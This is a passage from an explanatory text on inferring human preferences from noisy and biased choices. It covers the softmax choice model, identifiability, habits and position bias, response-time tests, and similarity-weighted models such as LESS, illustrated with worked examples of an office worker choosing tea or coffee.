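# Inferring human preferences from noisy and biased choices

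## Random error, systematic bias and the softmax model of choice

Preference inference means working out what people want from what they choose. Economists estimate demand this way, psychologists fit models of decision-making to laboratory choices, and AI developers train chatbots on people's votes between pairs of answers. In all these cases people make mistakes, so the observer, whether a person or an AI system, has to decide which choices to take at face value.

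Suppose an office worker buys one drink a day from a machine that sells tea and coffee. She says she likes tea better, but on 30% of days she buys coffee. These could be slips, made because the buttons are close together and she is half asleep. She might press whatever she pressed the day before, so that one coffee leads to a run of coffees. She might have a preference the observer has missed, such as for coffee after a bad night, in which case coffee was the better option on those mornings. Or she might still be finding out what the machine's tea tastes like. If she bought coffee half the time in the first month and a tenth of the time in the second, that would also average to 30%. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies choosers of this last kind, whose estimates of the rewards start out wrong and converge on the truth.

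The explanation matters to anyone who wants to act on the inference. If the coffees were slips, a colleague who offers to fetch her drink should bring tea every day. Otherwise, the colleague should ask how she slept.

Utility is a number for how much a person wants an outcome. For sequences of actions, such as the turns on a drive, it is usually called reward. A random error varies unpredictably from one choice to the next and averages out over many choices. A systematic bias recurs in the same direction under the same conditions, so observing more choices only makes it look more like a preference. The planner is the rule, including any flaws, that turns what a person wants into what they do. Misspecification is a mismatch between the observer's model of the person and how the person behaves.

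A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data would fix it uniquely, given the model's assumptions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) asks whether the rewards, beliefs and patience that together determine behaviour can be worked out from that behaviour. They cannot be uniquely recovered without further restrictions.

### The softmax formula

The standard model of random error gives each option a probability proportional to the exponential of its utility:

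P(a) = exp(β × U(a)) / Σ exp(β × U(b)), with the sum running over every option b on offer.

Machine-learning researchers call the softmax model of choice the softmax or Boltzmann model, and economists call it the logit. Its rationality parameter, β, sets how strongly choices follow utility. With two options, the probability of taking the better one is 1 / (1 + exp(−β × d)), where d is the difference in utility. If d is 1, the person takes the better option 50% of the time at β = 0, which is chance, 73% at β = 1, and 95% at β = 3.

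The tea drinker's log odds are ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, and under softmax this equals β × d. The utility difference d could be 0.85 with β = 1, or 0.28 with β = 3. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, points out that no amount of choice data can separate the two factors, because doubling every utility while halving β leaves every probability unchanged. β therefore has no "right" value until the scale of the utilities is fixed.

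Softmax errors also become rarer as the gap in value between the options grows. If the gap between tea and coffee doubled, her error rate would drop from 30% to about 16%. A person who presses a button without looking on 60% of days, and always takes tea on the rest, would also end up with coffee 30% of the time, but doubling the gap would not change her error rate. For this reason, *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), which fits choice models to the behaviour of chatbots, distinguishes such lapses from softmax noise.

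### Four routes to the formula

The exponential in softmax follows from two assumptions. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed the first in 1959, that the relative odds of two options should not depend on which other options are available. If the office worker buys tea and coffee at 7 to 3 and the machine starts selling soup, she buys less of both, but still at 7 to 3. This axiom fails when the new option is nearly a copy of an old one, such as a second brand of tea. The second assumption, which Pitis spells out, is that the odds depend only on the difference in utility. If tea beats coffee 2 to 1 and coffee beats soup 3 to 1, then tea must beat soup 6 to 1. The odds multiply while the utility differences add, and exponentials are the only increasing functions that turn sums into products.

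Economists approached it through random utility models, in which a person always chooses the option with the highest utility, but each option's utility gets a new random addition every time she chooses. Louis Thurstone used normally distributed additions in 1927. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, reports that independent, identically distributed additions yield Luce's formula only if they follow the extreme-value distribution, a bell curve with a longer tail on the high side.

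He also observes that one person who redraws her utilities every day is formally equivalent to a crowd of people with fixed but differing utilities, each of whom chooses once. This ought to worry anyone who reads the random part as error. Thirty coffees in a hundred purchases could come from one erratic tea lover, or from a hundred colleagues who made no mistakes, thirty of whom prefer coffee.

Both arguments apply only when there are at least three options. Pitis notes that with two options, any increasing function of the utility difference satisfies Luce's axiom, including Thurstone's normal curve. People who rate chatbot answers usually compare two at a time, so the axiom does not single out softmax for that kind of data.

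The maximum-entropy derivation of the softmax model starts from what the observer doesn't know. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) tried to infer what taxi drivers care about from GPS records of 25 drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. Inferring a reward function from observed sequences of actions is called inverse reinforcement learning. Each route has features, such as miles of interstate and number of left turns, and many probability distributions over routes reproduce the drivers' average features. The researchers chose the distribution with the highest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread one that matches those averages. It gives each route a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. On 7,403 held-out test trips, the model's most likely route overlapped with the driver's for 79% of the distance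 on average, compared with 72% for a model based on expected travel times.

Here the softmax applies to whole routes rather than to the choice at each junction, which affects the predictions. If a driver has three equally good routes and two of them share their first road, a softmax over routes gives each a probability of one third. A softmax at each junction gives one half to the route that starts on a different road and one quarter to each of the other two.

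The last route treats thinking as costly. In the account that Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, develop, a person starts with default choice probabilities p₀ and pays to move away from them. She picks the probabilities p that maximise

Σ p(x) U(x) − (1/β) Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/p₀(x)),

which is expected utility minus a charge for the information it takes to get from p₀ to p. The solution is p(x) proportional to p₀(x) × exp(β × U(x)). If the default is even across options, this is softmax, and β measures how cheap deliberation is. At β = 0 she stays with her default, and as β grows without limit she always finds the best option.

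An uneven default can represent a habit, and it changes the preference we infer from the same choices. Suppose the tea drinker's default is 50–50. Her 70% then implies β × d = 0.85 in favour of tea, as before. If her default is already 70% tea, the same record implies no preference. If her default is 90% tea, she must prefer coffee, by 1.35 on the same scale, and this preference raises her coffee drinking from one day in ten to three. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (2017) arrives at a formula of the same form for people who must spend effort to learn about their options. It is a logit in which each payoff shifts by the logarithm of the option's baseline probability. A person never chooses an option with a baseline probability of zero, whatever its payoff turns out to be.

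Pitis sees the agreement between such different derivations as evidence that the softmax form is structurally important, but it is weaker evidence about how people choose. Pitis offers his axioms as rules for how an agent should choose. Ziebart and colleagues' argument concerns what an observer may assume, and would hold however the driver actually made decisions. McFadden's random term need not represent error. Luce meant to describe human choice, and Ortega and Braun explain why a person with limited resources would fall short of the best option, but neither account explains why people would repeatedly err in the same direction. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) make this their main objection to softmax as a description of human decisions. They argue that noise alone does not capture how people misjudge very high and very low probabilities,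 weigh losses more heavily than gains and respond to how a question is framed.

### Inferring wants and flaws together

What the observer is after is a joint judgement about the person's utility and the person's planner. Bayes' rule gives it as

P(utility, planner | choices) ∝ P(choices | utility, planner) × P(utility, planner).

The last factor is the prior probability of each combination of preferences and decision-making flaws. The factor before it is the likelihood, the probability of the observed choices given that combination. Computing the likelihood requires a model of error.

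Suppose an observer skips the planner, assumes that people choose what they want, and sees someone choose tea on seven days and coffee on three. Under that assumption, the mixed choices rule out a preference for either drink, leaving only indifference, which would fit any record of choices. Ziebart and colleagues mention the same degenerate answer for driving, where a reward of zero everywhere makes every route optimal.

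Adding softmax noise makes the inference possible. If she prefers tea with β × d = 0.85, the probability of that ten-day record, in its exact order, is 0.7⁷ × 0.3³, or about 0.0022. If she prefers coffee equally strongly, it is 0.000075, about thirty times smaller. An observer who began with even odds is now 97% sure that she prefers tea.

Suppose the observer also considers the woman with the 90% tea default who prefers coffee. She too buys tea on 70% of days, so the record again has probability 0.0022. The two explanations are observationally equivalent, meaning they predict exactly the same behaviour. Observing ten thousand more days at the same machine would therefore leave their relative odds unchanged from the observer's prior.

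Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe someone who needs to cross a city and considers only walking or taking a taxi, because those have worked well before. Borrowing a friend's bicycle would be faster, but it never occurs to them. An observer who assumes this person considered every possible trip will wrongly conclude that they enjoy sitting in taxis.

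### Noise, a named bias or a learned one

Observers have dealt with the planner in three ways. The most common is to assume only softmax noise. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that developers who train a reward model on human votes typically hold β constant across people and questions, which treats every departure from the true reward as uniform noise. They illustrate how this goes wrong with the Linda problem, in which participants read about an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, then judge whether she is more probably a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the feminist bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

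Adding participants does not correct a systematic bias, because they err in the same direction. Horter and colleagues built training data in which the biased answer beat the correct one three times out of four. A softmax model fitted to these votes would estimate β × d as ln 3, or about 1.1, in favor of the biased answer, and more votes would make that estimate more precise. To reduce the effect of the bias, they have a language model guess which votes reflect it and lower β for those votes. This gives the votes less weight but never treats them as evidence for the other answer.

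The alternative is to build a particular bias into the planner. Cundy and Filan gave their model ready-made plans, like "take a taxi", alongside single actions. They tested it on Wikispeedia, a game in which players follow links from one Wikipedia article to try to reach another. The model predicted where players were heading considerably better than a standard model without such plans.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* includes a bias towards repetition, as a fixed bonus for whatever the chooser did last. Suppose the tea drinker takes tea on 90% of days that follow a tea day and on 23% of days that follow a coffee day, which still comes to 70% overall. The log odds of tea are then 2.20 after tea and −1.19 after coffee. Half their sum, 0.50, is her preference for tea, and half their difference, 1.69, is the effect of yesterday's choice.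 Plain softmax, using only the 70%, would have put her preference at 0.85. The order of her choices contains information that the overall percentage leaves out, but the observer could use it only if they had thought of repetition in advance.

This approach is weak because it relies on a list of known biases, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ask what happens when that list leaves out an important one. An alternative is to learn the bias from the same choices as the preferences, but a model of the person's planning that is flexible enough to learn any bias can also learn absurd ones. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that favouring simpler explanations does not rule out the possibility that a person reliably pursues the opposite of what they want.

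Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would consider only the errors one would expect from someone making sensible use of limited time and computing power. These include habits, which save planning. They think this restriction may avoid the problem, and it does make it implausible that a person acts against all their own wishes. It helps less with the coffee lover who has a tea habit, because someone trying to save planning might behave the same way. To detect her preference for coffee, the observer needs a different kind of evidence, such as what she buys from an unfamiliar machine.

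## Repeated choices between two options

One extra term in the softmax model for two options covers both the tea lover and the coffee lover with a tea habit, who each buy tea on 70% of days:

log odds of tea = βΔ + b

Δ is the utility of tea minus the utility of coffee. The new term, b, is a bias towards tea that does not depend on how much she wants it. It could come from habit or from the position of the button. When b is zero, this is plain softmax.

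A 70% rate means log odds of 0.85, which gives the observer one equation with two unknowns, so every value of β fits the record with some value of b. If Δ is 1, the record fits β = 0.85 with b = 0, β = 0.35 with b = 0.5, and β = 2 with b = −1.15. It even fits β = 0 with b = 0.85, in which case her choices don't depend on utility at all.

More trials reduce only the sampling error. After 100 independent choices, the 95% margin around her 70% is about 9 percentage points either way, and after 10,000 it is about 0.9. The observer then knows that βΔ + b lies between roughly 0.80 and 0.89, but still cannot tell how much of that sum comes from βΔ and how much from b.

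### Changing the stakes and swapping the sides

One remedy is to change Δ by a known amount. Suppose the observer can double it from 1 to 2. The four explanations above then predict different rates of choosing tea. With β = 0.85 and no bias, she should choose tea 84% of the time. For the other three pairs, in the order given, the rates are 77%, 95% and 70%. In general, β is the change in log odds divided by the change in Δ, and b is the log odds when Δ is zero.

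Two values of Δ are enough to fit a line, but testing whether the relationship is linear takes at least a third. For instance, if she presses a button at random on one day in ten, her rate of choosing tea can't exceed 95%, however good the tea gets, so the log odds will level off instead of continuing to rise as they would under softmax. The method also assumes that β stays the same as Δ changes. This assumption fails if people pay more attention to some comparisons than to others, as they may when they compare chatbot answers.

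If the bias comes from position, there is a simpler remedy, which experimenters call counterbalancing. Put tea on the left for half the trials and on the right for the other half. Suppose she chooses tea 82% of the time when it is on the left and 62% when it is on the right. A pull to the left helps tea in the first arrangement and hurts it in the second, so

βΔ + b = ln(0.82/0.18) ≈ 1.5

βΔ − b = ln(0.62/0.38) ≈ 0.5

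Half the sum gives βΔ = 1, and half the difference gives b = 0.5. The observer doesn't need to know Δ in advance.

Pooling the choices from both arrangements before converting to log odds makes the preference look weaker than it is. The effect is small here, where the pooled rate is 72% and the rate without any bias would be 73%. But if b were 3 instead of 0.5, she would choose tea 98% of the time when it was on the left and 12% when it was on the right. The pooled rate would be 55%, which implies βΔ = 0.2 when the true value is 1. The pooled data would still show that she prefers tea, but her clear preference would look like near indifference. The observer can avoid this by converting each arrangement's rate to log odds before combining them.

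The subtraction is also valid only if the pull to the left has the same strength in both arrangements and adds to the log odds. Suppose she presses the left button without looking on 20% of days and otherwise follows softmax with βΔ = 1. Her rates would be about 79% and 59%, and the same arithmetic would give βΔ = 0.82 instead of 1.

### When the bias belongs to the drink

If the office worker habitually reaches for the tea button wherever it is, swapping the buttons will not change her choice, so the estimate of her preference will include the habit.

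Changing the stakes doesn't remove this ambiguity either, unless the observer already knows how much she likes each drink. Suppose the observer cuts the price of tea by 10 pence and her rate of choosing tea rises from 70% to 78%. Her log odds rise from about 0.85 to 1.25, so each penny is worth about 0.04. At equal prices, she behaves as though tea were worth about 21 pence more than coffee. That 21 pence may reflect a liking for tea, a habit, or a strong liking for coffee outweighed by a stronger tea habit. If u is her unknown preference for tea in pence and x is the discount, the log odds are βx + (βu + b). Varying x lets the observer work out β and the sum βu + b, but not u and b separately.

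Another way to separate them is to change β by giving people less time. Ortega and Stocker (2016), in *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time*, tested Ortega and Braun's model, in which thinking uses limited resources. In that model, b is the log odds of the default, and more time raises β without changing the default.

Thirty people attempted puzzles made of six patches of black and white circles. They had to colour three central circles so that each patch matched at least one of them in colour and position. Exactly one of the eight possible colourings solved each puzzle. Participants trained with ten seconds per puzzle, then had 1.25, 2.5 or 5 seconds, without knowing in advance which.

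The estimated β rose with the time allowed. With less time, people fell back on a few favourite answers, mainly the one that had most often been correct, along with all black and all white. Plain softmax predicts that hurried choices spread evenly over all eight answers, and it fitted worse, with an average error of 0.050 bits against 0.035. Half of the participants saw the puzzles with the colours inverted, and their default answers were inverted too. So the defaults followed what people had learned about the puzzles, since a simple preference for black would not have reversed.

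Because these puzzles have correct answers, Ortega and Stocker could check their estimates. For all four puzzles that participants had trained on, the correct answer had the highest estimated utility.

The same reasoning gives a way to tell the two office workers apart. The tea lover has no habit and βΔ = 0.85. The coffee lover has a 90% tea default, so b = 2.20 and βΔ = −1.35. If both are hurried enough to halve β, the tea lover buys tea 60% of the time instead of 70%, because she makes more mistakes, while the coffee lover buys it 82% of the time instead of 70%, because she has less time to overrule her habit. This test works only if hurrying leaves the habit unchanged. If time pressure also makes people rely more on habit, a tea lover with a slight tea habit might also buy more tea.

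### The unit of utility

Unless the observer supplies a unit of utility, all of these methods recover only the product βΔ. Pitis's point about doubling every utility and halving β is half of a fuller result. Suppose b is zero, and two different pairs, β with U and β′ with U′, predict the same probabilities for every pair of options. Take one option, c, as a reference. The log odds must match, so for every other option a,

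β′(U′(a) − U′(c)) = β(U(a) − U(c)).

Rearranging gives U′(a) = (β/β′) × U(a) + a constant. Any two explanations that fit the choices can therefore differ only in the unit and zero point of utility, and changing either one, with β adjusted to match, gives an explanation that fits equally well. An observer can learn the ratio between two gaps in utility, for example that tea beats coffee by twice as much as coffee beats soup, but not the size of either gap.

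The usual solution is to fix a unit. Li and Xu (2026), in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model*, set the size of the noise to 1 for several common models, so utilities are measured in units of noise. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, instead set the utility of receiving nothing to 0 and that of the largest payment to 1. They can then estimate the size of the noise together with the utility of every payment in between.

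This is enough for comparisons within one person. If her utilities stay the same from morning to evening and her estimated β halves, she is making more errors in the evening. But it is not enough for comparisons between people. Suppose two colleagues' utilities both run from 0 for nothing to 1 for £100, but one has a β of 8 and the other a β of 4. The first might choose more carefully, or might want the money twice as much. The observer ruled out the second possibility by assumption when giving them the same range. Li and Xu likewise say that the noise parameter keeps its meaning only relative to the normalisation.

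People who make no errors cause a different problem. With softmax, the strength of a preference is estimated from how often people fail to choose the option they prefer, so someone who never fails provides very little information about it. If someone buys tea on all ten days, the likelihood keeps rising as βΔ increases, and the best-fitting preference is infinite. Statisticians usually add a penalty or a limit to keep the estimate finite, but Li and Xu point out that the size of the estimate then depends mainly on the penalty.

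Even with the unit fixed, an identifiable quantity may be hard to estimate in practice. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, simulated choices between uncertain prospects where the observer knows neither how likely the chooser thinks each outcome is nor how much she values it. β could be estimated precisely, but beliefs and utilities could not, because someone may take a gamble either because she expects to win or because she badly wants the prize. Adding gambles with stated probabilities makes the utilities identifiable in principle. At the sample sizes Helzner tried, with the total number of choices held equal, adding them reduced the uncertainty about the utilities by less than 1%.

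### Where the noise enters

So far the noise has applied to utilities. That seems harmless, but it can produce badly wrong estimates of how cautious people are. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, consider a choice between $5 for certain and a gamble that pays $60 with probability 0.1 and $1 otherwise. They use a standard formula for the utility of an amount of money m,

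u(m) = m^(1−ω) / (1−ω),

where ω measures risk aversion. (At ω = 1 the formula becomes ln m.) A person with ω = 0 cares only about the average payout. The higher ω is, the less the gamble is worth to her, and she should prefer the $5 whenever ω is above about 0.19.

Softmax turns these utilities into choice probabilities. With β = 1 and ω = 0, the gamble has an expected utility of 6.9 and the sure payment has a utility of 5, so she takes the gamble with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1.9)), or 87%. At ω = 0.75, the utilities are 4.71 and 5.98, and she takes it 22% of the time. At ω = 3, they are −0.45 and −0.02, and she takes it 39% of the time. The model therefore predicts that a very cautious person gambles more often than a moderately cautious one.

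| Risk aversion ω | Sure payment she values as much as the gamble | Chance of gambling, noise in utility | Chance of gambling, noise in ω |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $6.90 | 87% | 55% |
| 0.75 | $1.93 | 22% | 36% |
| 3 | $1.05 | 39% | 6% |

The reason is again the unit of utility. As ω rises, the formula squeezes utilities together. At ω = 3, $1 has a utility of −0.5 and every larger sum has a utility between that and 0. The noise stays the same size, so it overwhelms a difference that matters a great deal to the person. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that, beyond some level of risk aversion, the predicted chance of taking the riskier gamble rises as risk aversion increases. This holds for every pair of gambles in which one is riskier and neither is better for everyone, and for any noise that adds independent, identically distributed terms to these utilities.

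An observer who sees someone take this gamble 39% of the time can't tell whether ω is 3 or about 0.26, since both predict the same rate. If someone takes it only 6% of the time, no value of ω fits at β = 1, because the predicted rate never falls below about 22%. Larger payments make these problems worse, because the value of ω at which the predicted rate stops falling and starts rising moves down towards the point of indifference.

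Apesteguia and Ballester solve this by putting the noise in ω. On each occasion the person draws a slightly different level of risk aversion and then chooses without error. If the noise follows a logistic curve, the log odds of gambling are λ(0.19 − ω), where a higher λ means her risk aversion fluctuates less. The last column of the table uses λ = 1. The two columns can't be compared row by row because λ and β have different units, but the last one falls steadily, as it should.

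When both models were fitted to choices that 253 people had made in an earlier experiment, estimated average risk aversion was 0.66 with noise in utility and 0.75 with noise in ω. The gap was wider among the most risk-averse participants (1.46 compared with 1.87), as the theory predicts. The two models gave almost the same estimates of impatience, where the problem mostly affects payments much further apart in time than those used in experiments.

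Apesteguia and Ballester call the lower figures biased. They are biased if people's risk aversion fluctuates in this way, but that is also an assumption about people. *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models* (2024) accepts the criticism but argues that it may require too much regularity of a model of noisy choice.

Predictive accuracy doesn't decide between the two models either. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani (2023), in *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times*, fitted both models, with the same utility formula, to some of each person's choices between gambles and used them to predict the rest. In one dataset, the model with noise in utility predicted 58% of choices correctly and the one with noise in risk aversion 55%. In another, the figures were 51% and 59%. Neither model does much better than chance, so I would not take either estimate of ω as a measure of how cautious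 someone is.

### What response times add

Both models require the observer to assume a shape for the noise, and that assumption can determine which option the observer infers the person prefers. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) starts from the known result that if the noise can have any shape, as long as it averages zero, an observer cannot tell which of two options someone prefers from how often she chooses each one.

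Suppose that a customer gets 1 more unit of utility from tea than from coffee on 70% of mornings, and 3 more units from coffee than from tea on the other 30%. She buys tea 70% of the time, but coffee would give her 0.2 more units on average. An observer who assumes symmetric noise, as softmax does, will conclude that she prefers tea.

Lopsided noise like this can arise when a person's attitude to risk fluctuates. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues give the example of such a person choosing between 1 for certain and a 5% chance of 20. With their numbers, the person takes the certain payment 60% of the time, although the gamble has the higher utility on average.

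One way to infer how strongly someone prefers an option is to record how long each choice takes. People tend to decide faster when one option is much better than the other. Konovalov and Krajbich (2019), in *Revealed strength of preference*, note that earlier work has often found this pattern. If this pattern holds, a quick coffee purchase suggests that the person strongly preferred coffee that morning, and a slow one suggests that they only slightly preferred it.

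The test is to pick a cut-off time t and count how many choices of each drink she has made within t. If tea is level or ahead at every possible cut-off, she prefers tea or is indifferent, and if it is also strictly ahead at some cut-off, she prefers tea. In symbols, with p the share of tea choices and F the fraction of choices of each drink made by time t, the condition is

p × F_tea(t) ≥ (1 − p) × F_coffee(t) for every t.

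To see why this works, let v be the utility difference on a given morning, positive when tea is ahead. Tea choices faster than t are the mornings when v is above some size s, and coffee choices faster than t are the mornings when v is below −s. If tea leads at every cut-off, then P(v > s) is at least P(v < −s) for every s. The average of v equals the area between those two curves,

E[v] = ∫ [P(v > s) − P(v < −s)] ds, taken over all s from 0 upwards,

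so it can't be negative. The observer never needs to know how many seconds correspond to how much utility.

Say she makes 100 purchases. Of those she decides within one second, 12 are tea and 4 are coffee. Within two seconds the counts are 40 and 15, and in the end they are 70 and 30. If tea also leads at the cut-offs in between, she prefers tea. In the lopsided example, though, the 30 coffee purchases would all be the fastest, because coffee is ahead by 3 on those mornings. The test would then be inconclusive. It could not show that she prefers coffee, since tea leads in the full count.

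The method assumes that a bigger gap in utility means a faster choice, and that this relationship is the same for both drinks. These assumptions replace an assumption about noise. *Time is Knowledge* (Benkert, Liu and Netzer, 2024) shows how to relax the second one. If the coffee button is slower to reach, the observer can compare tea choices at one cut-off with coffee choices at a later one, and repeat the test for a range of such corrections.

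They also describe cases where the speed of a choice is a poor guide to the strength of the preference. People choose quickly between a trip to Paris and the same trip plus a dollar because the comparison is easy, even though a dollar hardly matters to them. Someone who notices that a problem is complicated before starting may also adjust how long she spends, so that her speed no longer reflects how much more she values one option than the other.

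A more basic limitation is that the test works only if the noise averages zero. A tea habit that adds 0.5 to the utility difference every morning makes tea choices more common and faster, so the test will classify it as a preference. An observer who uses response times does not have to assume a shape for the random error, but cannot detect a systematic bias from response times alone.

They can do so in combination with counterbalancing. Benkert and colleagues consider a choice presented in two versions, each of which pushes people towards a different option. They assume that both versions would push an indifferent person equally strongly. Suppose 80% of a group choose tea when the display favours tea, and 45% choose coffee when it favours coffee. The shares add up to more than 100% because some of these people are only following the display.

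Those people choose slowly, because their own preference is weak or opposes the push. So the observer lowers the cut-off until the two shares add up to 100%. If 65% choose tea within three seconds in the first version, and 35% choose coffee within three seconds in the second, then 65% truly prefer tea. This method does not require softmax, unlike the log-odds calculation for swapped buttons. Benkert and colleagues applied it to an existing experiment that also had a neutral version, and its predictions came close to what people chose in the neutral version.

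There is fairly good evidence, at least in the laboratory, that response times help. Benkert and colleagues report that just over 60% of the inconsistent choices in one dataset passed the test and so revealed a preference. That leaves nearly 40% undecided, so Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani also assume that noise is symmetric in order to predict new choices.

They then compare options through a common reference. Suppose someone usually chooses both tea and juice over water, but the observer has never seen her choose between tea and juice. For each drink, the observer finds the time by which she has chosen it over water in half of all trials. If the noise is symmetric, a shorter time means a larger average utility gap between the drink and water, so she prefers the drink with the shorter time. Comparing average response times would not work, because it ignores how often she chose water.

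Using this method on choices between gambles, Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani correctly predicted 76% of new choices in one dataset and 72% in the other. The standard models correctly predicted at most 60% and 59%. An earlier application to snacks correctly predicted 81% of choices. The method had no advantage over the standard models in predicting how often people would choose each gamble, which requires the noise to have the same shape for every pair.

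The method also needs a lot of data from each person. One of the datasets had 960 choices per participant, with every pair of gambles repeated 12 times in each of four conditions. Few people outside a laboratory make the same choice that often with their response times recorded.

### Choices and stated values

An observer could also ask people what each option is worth to them. In the 1970s Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people's answers can contradict their choices. People would often choose a bet with a high chance of a moderate prize over one with a low chance of a large prize, and then put a higher price on the second. Many researchers concluded that people have no stable preferences about such bets, and instead form preferences when asked, in a way that depends on the question.

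O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, ask whether unequal noise could explain the difference. Their basic requirement is that each person usually favors the same option under both methods. Someone who prefers the safe bet must choose it more than half the time and value it more highly more than half the time, but the two rates can differ.

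This allows group averages to differ widely between choosing and stating values. Suppose 60 people out of 100 prefer the safe bet. When choosing, they pick it 95% of the time, and the other 40 pick it by mistake 45% of the time. The safe bet's share is then 75%. When stating values, the first group favours it 55% of the time and the second group 5%, for a share of 35%. The majority response changes from the safe bet to the risky one even though nobody's preference has changed.

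O'Donoghue and colleagues collected 323 earlier experiments, along with 424 in which the same people both made choices and stated values. In 70–80% of them, people looked more cautious when choosing than when stating values, consistent with the earlier literature. But even under the strictest assumptions they considered about noise and differences between people, the gap between choices and stated values was larger than stable preferences and sampling error could explain in only 20% of the first set and 12% of the second.

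That result is weaker than it sounds, because stable preferences allow such a wide range of averages. Even the strictest assumptions permit half of all possible combinations. Linking each person's choices to their own stated values gives a much stronger test. When O'Donoghue and colleagues did this, assuming that preferences and noise both follow normal distributions, they rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of data.

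However, people were more cautious when choosing in about half of the groups and more cautious when stating values in the other half, so the differences did not follow the direction reported in the earlier literature. Choices were generally more cautious than stated values when the options were a sure payment and a gamble with two outcomes, and less cautious when the gamble had three. When both options were gambles with two outcomes, there was no consistent difference.

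Unequal noise can therefore account for much of the gap in group averages, but probably not for how individuals' answers differ. The second conclusion is uncertain because the stronger test rejects several assumptions jointly. The test could fail even if people's preferences are perfectly stable, because the noise is not normally distributed or because one way of asking pushes everyone's answers in the same direction.

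## Similar options and repeated mistakes

Suppose an office worker can walk to work through a gate on the left or right side of a park, and both routes are equally good. Softmax gives each a probability of 1/2. If a second gate then opens on the right, ten metres from the first, there are two nearly identical right-hand routes. Softmax now gives each of the three routes a probability of 1/3, so the probability of going left drops from 1/2 to 1/3, even though the new gate gives someone who would have gone left no reason to switch.

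The economist Gerard Debreu raised this objection in 1960, in a review of the book in which Luce set out his axiom. *The physics of (ir)rational choice* (Kruis, Maris and colleagues, 2019) quotes his example. A man offered a Debussy quartet or a Beethoven symphony picks Debussy with probability 3/5. He is indifferent between that recording of the symphony and one by another conductor. Luce's axiom keeps the odds of his choosing Debussy over either Beethoven recording at 3 to 2, so he must pick Debussy with probability 3/7 when all three are on offer. Adding the second recording would therefore make him more likely to choose Beethoven than Debussy. Intuitively, the probability of choosing Debussy should stay at 3/5 and the two Beethoven recordings should share the rest. Kruis and colleagues report that later experiments of this kind agree with this intuition.

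Near-copies also distort what an observer infers. Suppose the office worker prefers one side of the park by one unit of reward, with β = 1, and the observer wants to know which. With one route on each side, seeing her go right favours a preference for the right by 2.7 to 1. If the observer's list contains nine nearly identical routes on the right, seeing her go right favours that preference by only 1.25 to 1. Seeing her go left would favour a preference for the left by 5.9 to 1. An observer who uses softmax therefore learns too little from choices that have many near-copies and too much from choices that have few.

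### Weighting routes by similarity

Movements through space always have near-copies, because anyone can shift a path by a centimetre. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, therefore divide each route's softmax weight by a measure of how crowded its surroundings are:

P(route) ∝ exp(β × R(route)) / Σ s(route, other),

where R is the reward and the sum runs over every route, including the route itself. The similarity s is 1 for two routes with identical features, such as length and distance from an obstacle, and falls towards 0 along a bell curve as their features diverge. The name LESS stands for "Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections".

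If the two right-hand routes are exact copies, each has a similarity sum of 2, so each gets a probability of 1/4 and the left route keeps its 1/2. If their similarity is 0.5, the left route gets 43%. If it is 0, LESS reduces to softmax and the left route gets 1/3.

Bobu and colleagues tested this on 77 people who chose a path around an obstacle on a web page. Of the 40 who saw one good path on each side, 47.5% went left. The other 37 saw two extra paths on the right, and 41% of them went left. Based on the first group's choices, softmax predicted that 23% of the second group would go left, and LESS predicted 47.5%. A statistical test rejected only the softmax prediction.

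The test overstates the evidence because it treats the first group's 47.5% as exact. Allowing for chance variation in both groups raises the p-value for softmax from about 0.01 to about 0.08. People also favoured one of the three right-hand paths over the other two, which neither model predicted.

Adding a similar option can even make people more likely to choose the original. Kruis and colleagues describe an experiment in which 36% of people chose a nice pen over $6. When the choice also included a less attractive pen, 2% took it and the nice pen's share rose to 46%. LESS would wrongly predict a drop in the nice pen's odds relative to the money, because the two pens are similar.

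To test whether LESS recovers preferences, and not only whether it predicts choices, Bobu and colleagues ran simulations in which they set the true reward. Simulated people showed a robot how to cross a grid, and the robot had to infer whether they wanted to stay close to or far from two objects. Half of the simulated people chose paths according to LESS and half according to softmax, with 1,200 sets of demonstrations from each. The robot put more probability on the true reward when its model matched the one that had produced the demonstrations. So whether LESS recovers real people's preferences better than softmax depends on whether they choose as LESS describes, and the main evidence that they do is the web study.

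The observer must also know which differences people notice. Earlier models that account for similarity required this too. In one that Amos Tversky proposed in 1972, people eliminate options that lack some feature they want, so similar options compete mostly with each other. *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads* (2026) points out that an analyst must specify the similarities in such models, and instead estimates them from a neural network's internal representations of the options. In *SIRL* (2023), a robot learns them by asking people which two of three movements are most alike.

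### Twelve people and a robot arm

A robot arm can move in too many ways to list, so the observer compares each demonstration with a sample of alternatives. The number of near-copies a movement has therefore depends on the sample. Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a seven-jointed arm by hand as it carried a coffee mug. The three tasks were to keep the mug close to the table, away from a laptop, and away from the person's own body. The researchers drew ten samples at each of five sizes, from 10 to 1,000 movements, and measured how much the inferred preferences changed from sample to sample.

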